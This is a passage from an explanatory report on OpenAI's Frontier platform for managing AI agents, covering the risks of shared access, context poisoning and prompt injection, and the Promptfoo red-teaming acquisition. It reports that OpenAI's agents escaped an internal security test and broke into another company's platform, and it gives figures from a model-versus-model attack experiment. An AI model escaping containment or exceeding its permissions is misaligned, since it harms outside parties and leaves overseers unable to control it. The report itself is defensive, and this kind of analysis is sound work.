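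A shared manager can also catch problems that no single vendor can. The housing association's leak came from two agents' combined permissions, so only someone who could see both sets could have predicted it. If a supplier's mailbox turned out to contain malicious instructions, an administrator could use one screen to suspend every agent that reads it, instead of logging in to six products. Frontier can do this only for agents that are registered with it and that it can stop. That may exclude agents on other vendors' servers and the unregistered ones that Okta cites in its case for independent identity management.

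The disadvantage of a shared manager is that it concentrates access in one place. Someone who stole an administrator's login for Sierra's support agent could misuse that agent, but with a Frontier administrator's login, they might be able to widen the permissions of every agent in the company. Shared context creates a similar problem. If someone enters false bank details for a supplier into Frontier's business context, every agent that pays invoices could use them, whereas a mistake in one agent's notes misleads only that agent.

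Companies already accept this concentration from identity providers and cloud companies, because one well-guarded system is usually easier to defend than many neglected ones. For a firm that already has dozens of agents, putting them under one manager will probably reduce the risk, provided it doesn't also give them more data and let them freely pass work to each other. But shared data and handoffs between agents are two of Frontier's main attractions. A cautious firm could register all its agents at once, then add these features one at a time. It could also keep its strictest limits, such as the maximum payment an agent can make, in the accounting software, where someone with a stolen Frontier login can't change them.

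Customers also have to trust OpenAI to contain agents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July 2026 the company's agents escaped an internal security test run with reduced safeguards and broke into another company's platform.

### Promptfoo and testing before release

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a company whose software tests AI applications for security flaws, and build the technology into Frontier. The tests include *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the companies didn't disclose the terms.

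OpenAI planned to make automated tests for prompt injection, data leaks and misuse of tools a standard part of Frontier. It also promised reports that would help customers document their tests and track changes over time. The tests examine what an agent does when someone tries to mislead it, which a SOC 2 report does not cover. In March, the purchase of Promptfoo still had to meet the usual closing conditions. In November, OpenAI's product page for Frontier did not mention Promptfoo or red-teaming, so a buyer should ask which of the promised tests are available.

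Testing may be one of the easier parts of management to extend to outside agents, because a tester can send an agent inputs and check what it does without seeing its code or instructions. The housing association could test another vendor's email agent this way if the vendor agreed and supplied a practice version that couldn't email real people. It would also have to test the email and records agents together, because the pair could leak a tenant's file even if each agent passed alone. It would have to repeat the tests whenever a vendor changed its model or an administrator connected another system.

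A good test result shows only that an agent can resist attackers about as capable as the one used in the test. In experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon resisted almost every attack from weaker Gemini models, but when Argon itself was the attacker, with the same 150 tries, it succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios. OpenAI has an advantage because it can test its customers' agents against attacks from its strongest models before criminals have anything as good.

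The purchase also means OpenAI owns a test that customers may use to compare its agents with competitors'. OpenAI said it would keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version, which anyone can inspect and run. A customer that doubts a result in Frontier, or a vendor whose agent failed, can therefore repeat at least some of the tests on its own machines.
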